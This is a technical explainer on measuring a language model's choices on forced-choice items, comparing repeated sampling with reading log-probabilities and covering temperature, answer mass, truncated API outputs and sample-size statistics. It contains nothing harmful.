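# Sampling and log-probabilities as two ways to measure a language model's choices, and how to check that they agree

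## One choice, two ways to read it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers often want to know what a model would choose, such as which of two outcomes it favours or which of two wrongs it rates as worse. They usually use a multiple-choice question, which they can score in two ways. They can ask it many times and count the answers (the sampling route), or ask it once and read the probability the model gives to each answer letter (the log-probability route).

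In the simplest case, sampling and log-probabilities must give the same number, as a matter of arithmetic. Most real cases are less simple, and a gap between the numbers can come from the model, the wording of the question, a software setting or a bug in the scoring code.

### From text to a probability

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background.

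For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature $\tau$ is a setting outside the model, and we keep it at 1 for now. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

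*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with a four-token vocabulary, where the logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, roughly 19.13, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A list like this, with one probability for every token in the vocabulary, is called the next-token distribution, and both sampling and log-probabilities start from it.

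Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, instead of the probability itself. For the top token in the toy case, this is ln 0.637, or about −0.45. Logarithms are useful because the probability of a string of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and such products soon become too small for a computer to store accurately. Taking logarithms avoids this problem by turning the product into a sum. The exponential of a log-probability gives the original probability.

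The model outputs only probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks the token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, while a sampling decoder draws one at random according to the probabilities. In a simple method Hydari and Iqbal describe, the decoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. The decoder adds that token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

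Temperature and truncation settings change the distribution before the draw. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, a temperature above 1 flattens it, and a temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. In the toy case, the top token's probability is 0.637 at a temperature of 1, 0.869 at 0.5 and 0.453 at 2. Truncation removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting top-p to 1 turns off top-p truncation.

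### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Whether an answer letter is a likely next token depends on how the developers trained the model. Every model starts as a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes as a network that has learned one skill, predicting the next token, from a very large amount of text. A base model given a question may well continue with another question, since lists of questions are ordinary text.

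Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and commonly also on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. The resulting model answers questions, but it still predicts the next token, and as Barolo points out, both kinds of training work by reshaping the probabilities. An evaluator who finds a strong leaning in an instruction-tuned model therefore can't assume that its base model leans the same way.

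Reasoning models are trained further, often with rewards for reaching answers that a program can check, and they write out their working, here called a rationale, before they answer. These types can come from the same base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three variants made from one base model, including one that learned from long thinking traces and an Instruct variant that answers without a rationale.

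Anyone measuring a model's choices needs to know where the answer letter will appear. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of model preferences, used two wordings of the same question for this reason. With reasoning off, the prompt asked for only "A" or "B", so the letter should be the first token. With reasoning on, the prompt invited the model to take its time and finish with a line of the form "Answer: A". The researchers extracted the letter from that line, which might come hundreds of tokens into the response.

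### A dilemma with two answers

A forced-choice item asks the model to pick one of a fixed set of options. Researchers have long used this format to study people. Much of its current use on language models follows Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who in *Utility Engineering* showed models two possible states of the world at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which one they would prefer. They treated the preference as a probability because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and found that a single fitted ranking per model and topic predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing.

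Here is a small item of the same kind, which will serve as the example from now on:

> A friend has written a short story and asks what you think of it. You found it dull. Option A: tell her so, and explain why. Option B: praise the two scenes that work and leave out the rest. Reply with only A or B.

Neither option harms anyone, and there is no correct answer. Suppose an instruction-tuned model reads this text and gives the token A a probability of 0.75 and the token B a probability of 0.25. The odds are three to one, so the gap between the two logits is ln 3, about 1.10. The log-probabilities are −0.29 and −1.39.

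The quantity of interest is the choice rate: the probability that the model picks a given option under stated conditions. For candour in this item it is 0.75. The words "under stated conditions" matter a lot. The softmax takes in the whole text so far, so if someone rewrites the last sentence of the prompt, or puts the kind option first, the logits can change and the choice rate with them. Change the temperature and the rate changes even though the logits don't. So there is no such thing as the model's choice rate for candour over kindness, full stop. There is a rate for this prompt with these decoding settings, and a different rate for the next prompt. (Researchers often average over several prompts. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the counts. That is a sensible thing to do, but the result is an average of two choice rates, and it can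 hide a large difference between them.)

Now run the sampling route on the item, at temperature 1 and with no truncation. The decoder draws a random number. If the number falls in the first three quarters of the line the output is A, otherwise it is B. Write $X_n = 1$ if the $n$-th answer is A and $X_n = 0$ if it is B. Each $X_n$ has an expected value of 0.75, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so

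$$E\left[\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_N}{N}\right] = 0.75$$

for any number of samples $N$. With 1,000 samples the expected count is 750. An actual run will usually land within thirty or so of that, because of sampling error.

This result follows from how the two routes work, not from an empirical finding about language models. The log-probability route reads the probability 0.75 directly, while the sampling route draws answers at random with that probability and estimates it by counting them. If an evaluator runs both routes on an item that meets these conditions and gets 0.75 from log-probabilities but 0.60 from a thousand samples, they can reasonably conclude that something in the setup is broken. The two pieces of code may have sent slightly different prompts, or the scoring code may have counted some of the A answers as B.

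The item as described is idealised. A real model's softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, including "Both" and the "I" that would begin "I would tell her". The answer mass is the total probability on the tokens that count as answers, and in the idealised item it is exactly 1.

### Why evaluators count, and why they read

Log-probabilities can give the same number as a thousand samples, but some models don't provide them, so sampling is sometimes the only option. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models can find the moral of a fable, compared the two ways of scoring. Log-probabilities were available from self-hosted models and, for the 20 most likely tokens, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but not from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the reasoning models in the test.

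Buchanan and Foster (2026) also chose their method according to the access they had to each model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, they measured attitudes to financial risk in twelve models. They read logits from the seven whose weights are public. For the five commercial models, they asked the same questions repeatedly and estimated risk attitudes from the answer counts.

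Researchers also have better reasons to sample than necessity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, sampled even though they used only models with public weights, whose probabilities they could have read. They were studying inconsistent preferences, such as when a model prefers joke 1 to joke 2, joke 2 to joke 3, and joke 3 to joke 1. They took 50 items in each of four domains (jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes) and asked about every pair, using four wordings, both orders and randomly chosen letters as labels, with several samples for each combination. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, so each round of sampling takes 9,800 queries per model and domain. They threw out answers they could not parse and counted the rest.

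Chawla and colleagues concluded from the counts that, in nearly all cases, a single ranking plus random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, and they argued that several rankings coexist inside one model. They wanted to know how much the single draw a chatbot user receives can vary, and sampling suits that question. Sampling also let them treat reasoning models like the others, by waiting for the rationale to end and then taking the letter.

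The main reasons to read probabilities instead of sampling are that it is more precise and takes fewer model runs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for example a boy setting traps for stray cats or a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. Each wrong stood for one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. They labelled the two situations 1 and 2, took the probability of each label as the first token of the answer, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling changed little because the two labels already held nearly all of the probability. With 126 pairs, each shown in two orders, the experiment took 252 readings per model, whereas sampling each question 1,000 times would have taken 252,000 samples.

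They needed the precision to test for transitivity, which means that a model that rates the first wrong as worse than the second, and the second as worse than the third, should also rate the first as worse than the third. The weaker test required every choice to follow one fixed ranking with a probability of at least one half, and the stricter test raised that threshold to nine tenths. A choice rate of 0.75, as in the item about the short story, would pass only the weaker test. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 passed at one half and only 8 at nine tenths. An estimate made by counting samples can fall on the wrong side of a threshold like these. If the true rate is 0.52, about three in ten runs of 100 samples will come out below one half, and the evaluator will record a preference in the wrong direction.

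When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two situations in the same study, the resulting ranking (or the pattern of violations, where there was no ranking) changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Each probability was exact for its own prompt, but it wasn't a stable fact about the model's morals. They also acknowledge that treating the probability of a first token as a preference is an assumption, and they ran every model with reasoning off because they could not extract token probabilities after the model had reasoned.

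Buchanan and Foster give a further reason, from economics, to read the logits where possible. They prove that sampling from the softmax is equivalent to adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell, and are scaled by the temperature. This is the standard economic model of how people choose among a few options. Economists have to infer the fixed part of a person's scores from many observed choices, but in an open model the fixed part is the logit, which they can read directly. In the item about the short story, the candid option's logit is 1.10 higher, and a single pass through the model is enough to show this. The mathematics alone can't settle whether that gap should be called a difference in "utility".

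The reasoning so far assumes an unusually simple item. With other items or settings, the model might give a fifth of its probability to tokens other than A and B, the temperature might be left at 0.7, or the model might write two paragraphs about friendship before choosing a letter. In each case, the evaluator can still count answers and look up the probabilities of A and B as the first token, but the two numbers may no longer measure the same thing.

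## Reading the choice from log-probabilities

To read a choice rate from log-probabilities, an evaluator runs the model once on the question and compares the probabilities of the answer tokens at the point where the answer should begin. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from laying out the prompt badly or counting the wrong tokens as answers.

### Finding the answer position

Developers train an instruction-tuned model on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn starts and stops. Software should put the item about the short story in this layout before passing it to the model: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The next-token distribution to read is the one immediately after that final marker. If the software omits the final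 marker, the model still computes a valid distribution, but it covers whatever might follow the user's last sentence, and the letters A and B may get very little probability.

A base model has no chat template, so evaluators usually end the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:" and read the log-probabilities of the next token. In ordinary text a space would follow the colon, and most tokenizers have a single token for a letter with a space before it, separate from the token for the letter alone. If the prompt already ends with the space, the model has to continue from a token break that rarely occurs in its training text, which can spread the probability over unexpected tokens.

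The question must also be worded so that the answer appears at the token position the evaluator reads. Wasson and colleagues told their models to respond with only a number, so that the first token would contain the whole choice. They ran Llama 4 themselves and took its logits from a single forward pass, without generating any text. For the four commercial models, they asked the provider to return the most probable tokens at the first position.

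An evaluator can check all of this by printing the twenty most probable tokens at the chosen position. If the answer letters dominate the list, the setup probably works. If the list also includes "I", "Both", "Option" and a pair of asterisks (which open bold type in many chatbots' replies), the evaluator has to decide how to treat those tokens.

### Adding up the spellings of an answer

The same answer can appear as several tokens. "A", "A" with a leading space and lower-case "a" have separate entries in the vocabulary and separate probabilities. They are mutually exclusive ways for the reply to begin, so the evaluator should add their probabilities. If $V_A$ is the set of tokens that count as answer A, then

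$$P_A = \sum_{t \in V_A} P(t \mid x)$$

and likewise for B. Software returns log-probabilities, which can't simply be added, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. The usual remedy is a function called log-sum-exp, which takes the exponential of each log-probability, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the total:

$$\log P_A = m + \log \sum_{t \in V_A} e^{\ell_t - m}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ and $m$ is the largest of them. Subtracting $m$ and adding it back leaves the result unchanged and keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) used this function to combine the log-probabilities of "Yes" and its leading-space version in a study of 12 open-weight models.

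Suppose the model gives the bare A a probability of 0.24, the A with a leading space 0.06, and the bare B 0.10. The two log-probabilities for A are −1.43 and −2.81, and their log-sum-exp is −1.20, the logarithm of 0.30. Counting only the bare letters compares 0.24 with 0.10 and gives 0.71 for candour. Including the spaced A compares 0.30 with 0.10 and gives 0.75. The difference is small here, but it would have the same size and direction on every run, so repeating the measurement would not reveal it.

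It's also possible to count too much probability for a label. "A" is an English word, so a reply that begins "A good friend would..." starts with the same token as a reply that consists of the letter A. This doesn't happen with B, so the error always favours A. Checking the next token helps, because an end-of-turn marker or a full stop after the A means that it was a label. Labelling the situations in a two-option item 1 and 2, as Wasson and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

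### The renormalised probability and the answer mass

Now let the item about the short story behave like a real one. At the first position the model gives A a total of 0.30 and B a total of 0.10. The other 0.60 goes to tokens that aren't answers: 0.14 to "I", 0.13 to "Both", 0.12 to "Option", 0.11 to the two asterisks, and 0.10 to a long tail of others. Two formulas describe the result:

$$M = P_A + P_B \qquad\qquad \hat{p}_A = \frac{P_A}{P_A + P_B}$$

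$M$ is the answer mass, here 0.40. The renormalised probability $\hat{p}_A$ is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$, the same as for the idealised item.

Renormalising gives 0.75 in both cases because it is equivalent to applying the softmax to the two answer logits alone, and the gap between those logits is ln 3 in both. The result would still be 0.75 if A had probability 0.003 and B had 0.001. It is the probability that the reply starts with A, given that it starts with A or B. When the answer mass is 0.40, 60% of replies start with neither.

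A reply that starts with neither letter may still end in a choice, which only the rest of its text can show. Assuming that a reply beginning with a label keeps to it, the choice rate for candour lies between $P_A$ and $1 - P_B$, an interval of width $1 - M$. For this item, the rate is 0.30 if all the other replies end in B and 0.90 if they all end in A. A reader given only "0.75", without the answer mass, couldn't tell that the model may still clearly prefer tact. Reporting only the answer mass would be no better, since it doesn't show which option is ahead.

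Wasson and colleagues report both numbers. Their mean answer mass was 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini and 0.984 for Llama 4. Gemini sometimes gave probability to replies such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. For a typical reading from GPT-5.2, the interval is about 0.0001 wide, so the renormalised probability is practically equal to the choice rate. The average for Llama 4 is less conclusive, because a mean of 0.984 over 252 readings could come from a small shortfall in every reading, or from four readings with no answer mass and 248 with an answer mass of 1. An evaluator can rule out the second case by publishing the answer mass for each item, or at least the lowest value.

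Some researchers adjust the probabilities further before using them. Bhatt and Ivanova found that models are biased towards particular labels whatever the question, with a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-no items. To remove this bias, they took about 100 questions in which every answer was correct equally often, averaged each label's log-probability over them, and subtracted that average from the label's log-probability on each remaining question. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to about 88%. But when they applied a correction to a different prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten.

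A correction like this suits a test of knowledge better than a measurement of choice. The item about the short story has no correct answer, so the evaluator has no correct answers by which to balance the calibration questions. The bias towards a label is also part of the behaviour users see, because a model that favours "No" will say "No" more often when sampled. If the evaluator removes the bias from the log-probabilities but not from the samples, the correction alone will make the two measurements disagree.

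### Options longer than one token

Some evaluators skip the letters and score the text of each option. For an option $o$ that consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\log P(o \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \log P(w_l \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{l-1})$$

With an open model, one pass over the question and the option gives the log-probability of each token in the option. Adding these gives the summed score, which tends to favor shorter options regardless of their content, because each additional token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1.

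A common way to correct for length is to divide the sum of an option's token log-probabilities by its number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised score. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026), a study of how 14 open models process multiple-choice prompts, used this score and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer.

Dividing each option's log-probability by its length can reverse the options' ranking. In the item about the short story, suppose the candid option, "tell her so, and explain why", takes 7 tokens and the kind option, "praise the two scenes that work and leave out the rest", takes 11.

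| | Candid option | Kind option | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 7 | 11 | |
| Summed log-probability | −8.4 | −11.0 | Candid, by 2.6 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −1.20 | −1.00 | Kind, by 0.20 |

On the summed score, the candid text is about 13 times as probable as the kind one, which renormalises to 0.93 for candour. Treating the means as if they were log-probabilities gives candour 0.45. The model's output is the same in both rows, so dividing by length is enough to turn a strong preference for candour into a weak preference for kindness.

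Only the summed score can be compared directly with sampling frequencies. It is the log-probability that the decoder produces this exact string next, so the log of the string's observed frequency approaches it as the number of samples grows. The mean per token isn't the log-probability of any reply the model could give, so it has no corresponding frequency. It may still be a better guide to which option the model would endorse, but that needs a separate argument.

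Even the summed score measures the probability of one wording, but an evaluator usually wants the probability of an answer. Suppose a model answering freely would write "Tell her the truth" with probability 0.12, "Be honest with her" with 0.10, "Say it was dull" with 0.08 and "Praise the good scenes" with 0.15. The three honest replies have a total probability of 0.30, twice that of the kind one. But if the evaluator listed only "Tell her the truth" and "Praise the good scenes" as options, the kind reply would lead by 0.15 to 0.12. Ari Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021, because different wordings of one answer compete for the same probability.

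One response to this problem, which Holtzman's group helped to establish, is to measure how much including the question raises an option's probability. A stock phrase then gets no credit for being likely in any context. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a score of this kind with summed scores, length-normalised scores and label probabilities, using four models that are now old and questions about irony, humour, metaphor and other non-literal language. No method was best in every case. Labels worked best for three of the models, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better when it wrote its answer freely, and for that model even scoring the option texts worked better than using labels.

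Tsvilodub and colleagues could judge the methods against the intended answers and against people's answers. An evaluator studying a dilemma can do neither, and could unknowingly pick the score that gives the more interesting result. It is safer to choose the score before looking at any output. Labels have another advantage here because they are usually one token long, which makes the sum and the average of the log-probabilities the same. But the result then depends on the model connecting each letter with the option it stands for.

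### Interfaces that return only a few tokens

Someone who runs an open model can read the whole next-token distribution. A commercial API typically returns only the top 5 or top 20 tokens at each position, so an answer can be missing from the list.

This happens in the item about the short story. The five most probable first tokens are A (0.30), "I" (0.14), "Both" (0.13), "Option" (0.12) and the asterisks (0.11). B is sixth with 0.10, so a top-5 interface leaves it out. (This example assumes that each letter has a single spelling.) Code that treats a missing option as having zero probability will report 1.00 for candour, when the correct value is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

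The list still limits how probable a missing token can be. The token can't be more probable than the least probable token returned, here 0.11, and it can't exceed the probability left over, which is 1 minus the sum of the list, here 0.20. B's probability is therefore between 0 and 0.11, and the renormalised probability of A is between 0.30/0.41, or 0.73, and 1. That interval includes the true value of 0.75. Its upper end is 1 because the list gives no lower limit above 0 for B.

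In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in the role of 2,420 groups of people from 59 countries. They then compared the models' distributions of answers with those of the real respondents. Sampling every combination many times would have been expensive, so they read the probabilities of the top 20 first tokens instead, after checking that text answers gave very similar results. When an answer option was missing from the top 20, they estimated its probability. Options are more likely to be missing for the questions that have ten or so.

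Their rule, which they took from a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, starts from the leftover probability $r$. If $K$ options are missing, each receives

$$\tilde{p} = \min\left(\frac{r}{K},\; p_{\text{cap}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{cap}}$ is the probability of the least probable option that did appear. The code then rescales all the options to add up to 1. In the item about the short story, $r$ is 0.20, one option is missing, and the only option on the list is A, so the cap is 0.30. B receives 0.20, and the renormalised probability of A comes out at 0.60.

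The true figure is 0.75, and B's probability can't be 0.20, because a token that probable would have been on the list. The cap uses only the options that appeared and ignores the other returned tokens, whose probabilities set a tighter limit. Jian and colleagues note that an equal share of the leftover doesn't bound any option's real probability. With 20 tokens instead of 5, the leftover is usually much smaller, and so is the error. Their fallback calls for more caution, because it gives every option the same probability when none appears among the 20 tokens. That result looks the same as one from a perfectly undecided model, and a reader could distinguish the two only by the answer mass.

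In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven models in games about shared resources, such as deciding how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a common pool. They measured how much probability a pre-filled number attracted. For each case, they added up the probability on valid answers among the model's top 5 output tokens, a total they call coverage. They never estimated the missing probability, and if coverage fell below 0.90, they excluded the case from every analysis that needed the full distribution. The item about the short story would fall far below that threshold.

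Exclusion avoids invented numbers, but it doesn't remove cases at random. Suppose a tokenizer has one token for each number from 0 to 30, and a model gives all 31 equal probability. The five tokens on the list would hold 5/31 of the probability, or about 0.16, and the case would drop out even though all the probability is on valid answers. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one number passes easily. Montero-Porras and colleagues acknowledge that models which spread their probability may fall below the threshold. The remaining cases therefore over-represent confident choices, and their average may overstate how strongly the models favour one answer.

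Numbers raised another difficulty, because some tokenizers split 23 into "2" and "3". Montero-Porras and colleagues rebuilt the probability from the digits with the chain rule:

$$P(23) = P(\text{first digit } 2) \times P(\text{second digit } 3 \mid \text{first digit } 2)$$

If the first digit is 2 with probability 0.6, and a 3 follows it half the time, then 23 has a probability of 0.30. A script that looks only at the first digit would wrongly assign the answer 2 the full 0.6. To avoid this, a single digit was counted as an answer only when the next token ended the reply. If the reply ends after 2% of the initial 2s, the answer 2 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

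In a single response, an interface lists alternatives for the second digit only for the first digit that the model generated. If the reply was 18, the list shows what could have followed the 1 but not what could have followed a 2. Getting the alternatives after a 2 requires another request in which the answer already begins with 2, and some providers don't allow this. Montero-Porras and colleagues dropped a large Qwen model because its provider restricted such requests.

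### Which models return log-probabilities

By late 2026 the most capable commercial models mostly don't provide log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Its 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that models in the GPT-6 family can return log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". Some of the models don't have that setting, so they can't return log-probabilities at all.

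The table's entries for the other providers come from researchers' experience. Wasson and colleagues queried their models between January and April 2026, and the table shows the number of tokens they requested, which may be below the maximum.

| Model | Log-probabilities | According to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | OpenAI |
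| GPT-5.2 | Top 5, reasoning off | Wasson and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Top 5, reasoning off | Wasson and colleagues |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Top 8, reasoning off | Wasson and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top 20, reasoning off | Wasson and colleagues |
| Claude | None | Wasson and colleagues; Montero-Porras and colleagues |
| Llama 4, run locally | Whole vocabulary | Wasson and colleagues |

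The sources disagree about whether Gemini exposes log-probabilities. Montero-Porras and colleagues left it out because they said it doesn't, while Wasson and colleagues obtained 20 per position from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two groups may have considered different Gemini models or used different software to access them. Montero-Porras and colleagues sent all their requests through LiteLLM, a program that gives many providers' models a common interface. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can read the full distribution and ignore the limit of five.

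Support can also change during a study. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 had begun to fail after working until a few days before. Another user tested four models and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for as few as two. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 was returning 20, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The tests also showed that a request succeeded but returned no log-probabilities if it gave the number of alternatives and omitted the separate setting that turns log-probabilities on. A script that fills missing values with a default would keep running without reporting the problem.

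An evaluator who gets log-probabilities also needs to know whether the provider computed them before or after applying the temperature. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 doesn't specify. Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 1, where both versions are the same. At a temperature of 0.5, the candour odds would be three to one using values taken before scaling, but nine to one using values taken after, which is a renormalised probability of 0.90. At a temperature of 0, which many evaluators choose out of habit to make outputs repeatable, values taken after scaling would put all the probability on A.

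If a model accepts a custom temperature, the evaluator can test whether the provider computes log-probabilities before or after temperature scaling. The evaluator sends the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and compares the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B. If the gap stays at 1.10, the provider computes them before scaling. If it doubles to 2.20 at the lower temperature, the provider computes them after scaling, and multiplying the gap by the temperature restores the original. This corrects the renormalised probability but not the answer mass. In the item about the short story, halving the temperature raises the answer mass from 0.40 to about 0.61, and undoing this exactly would require the probabilities of all the tokens that the interface doesn't return.

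## Measuring the choice by repeated sampling

To measure a choice rate by sampling, the evaluator fixes the decoding settings, sends the same prompt n times and labels each reply as one of the options, a refusal or unparseable. An option's choice rate is its count divided by the total number of replies, and the evaluator has to decide whether that total includes refusals and unparseable replies.

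Each request has to start a new conversation. Asking for a hundred answers in one reply would take fewer requests, but each answer would then influence the ones after it. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for lists of hundreds of numbers that followed a stated distribution, such as 2 with probability 0.7 and 1, 3 and 4 with probability 0.1 each. Averaged over a whole list, the token probabilities matched the counts to within 0.04 per number. But at individual steps, four of the models, including Qwen 2.5, typically gave a single number a probability above 0.9, and that number changed along the list. The share of 2s in such a list reflects how the model composes a list, and it can be far from the probability that the model answers 2 when asked for one number.

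### What the decoding settings do to the rate

In the idealised item about the short story, A has a probability of 0.75 and B has 0.25. Dividing the logits by the temperature $\tau$ raises the odds to the power $1/\tau$:

$$\frac{p_\tau}{1-p_\tau} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

| Decoding settings | Odds of A to B | Choice rate for candour |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
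| Temperature 0.8 | 3.9 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | B removed | 1.00 |
| Greedy | B never picked | 1.00 |

Top-p 0.7 removes B because A alone reaches the threshold. At top-p 0.8 both tokens remain and the rate is 0.75 again. Every rate in the table is correct for its own settings, but only the top row should match log-probabilities read at a temperature of 1. An evaluator who leaves the settings at the provider's defaults may not know which row applies. Chawla and colleagues sampled each model at the default temperature in its configuration. That suits their interest in what users receive, but models with different defaults were sampled under different conditions.

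A greedy decoder returns A whether A's probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so its answer shows only which option is more likely, and asking again adds almost nothing. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, which refused 98 of them under greedy decoding. They then sampled up to 50 replies per request at a temperature of 1 and estimated that the model refused only about 94 of the requests more than 95% of the time. For about four requests that had looked safe, then, the model would fail to refuse at least 5% of the time. Their sampling used top-p 0.9, so even these figures may miss some rare replies.

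Greedy decoding can also bias an average over many items. In *GYROval* (2026), Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues cite an example from Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. These numbers arise, for example, when the items' choice rates $p$ have density $2p$ between 0 and 1, so that high rates are more common than low ones. At temperature 1, the expected score is the average rate, $\int_0^1 2p^2\,dp = 2/3$. Greedy decoding scores each item as 1 if its rate is above one half and as 0 otherwise, so the score becomes 3/4, the share of items with rates above one half. Drawing more greedy answers would not bring the score back to 2/3.

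### How many answers to draw

If the true rate is $p$ and the draws are independent, the standard error of the sampled rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the item about the short story, the standard error is 0.043 at n = 100, so about 95% of runs of 100 draws will give a rate between 0.67 and 0.83. The standard error falls to 0.022 at n = 400 and 0.014 at n = 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many draws. Sampling noise also weakens any correlation between sampled rates and another measure.

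The formula fails when all the replies agree. If 20 draws give 20 As, the estimated rate is 1 and the estimated standard error is 0, although a model with a true rate of 0.9 would produce such a run about one time in eight. Longjohn and colleagues avoid this problem with a Bayesian estimate. They start from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After $r$ As in $n$ draws, the updated distribution is

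$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\; \beta + n - r)$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. The 95% interval is then 0.84 to almost 1 for 20 As in 20 draws, and 0.66 to 0.82 for 75 As in 100 draws. The Wilson interval, a common non-Bayesian alternative, gives nearly the same ranges.

Longjohn and colleagues also tried dividing the draws unevenly among the prompts. Their algorithm sampled whichever prompt would most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts had a rate above a chosen threshold. In a comparison of two models' answers, the estimate stabilized sooner with this method than with cycling through the prompts in order. The method made no clear difference in the refusal test, where most prompts had rates well above the threshold.

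Extra draws make the rate for one item more precise, but they don't replace extra items. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models 225 scenarios about cultural values, with at least 30 draws per scenario at a temperature of 0. Because the draws for a scenario were nearly identical, they analysed scenarios instead of replies. Treating 6,750 replies as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. They also cite a study by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. An evaluator who wants an average over a topic should therefore use most of the available draws to cover more items, more wordings and both option orders. Checking a log-probability for a particular prompt still requires many draws of that prompt.

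### Choices too rare to count

If a model picks an option once in 1,000 replies on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ sampled replies is $1 - 0.999^n$. That chance is under 10% for 100 replies and reaches 95% only at about 3,000. If an option never appears in $n$ replies, its rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.

An evaluator who sees a rare answer once still knows little about how rare it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability. An evaluator would need about 100,000 draws to measure a rate of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001. If the answer is a single token and the model is open, one pass gives its log-probability, which is −6.91 for a rate of 0.001.

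Rare answers matter when a model has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the formula

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

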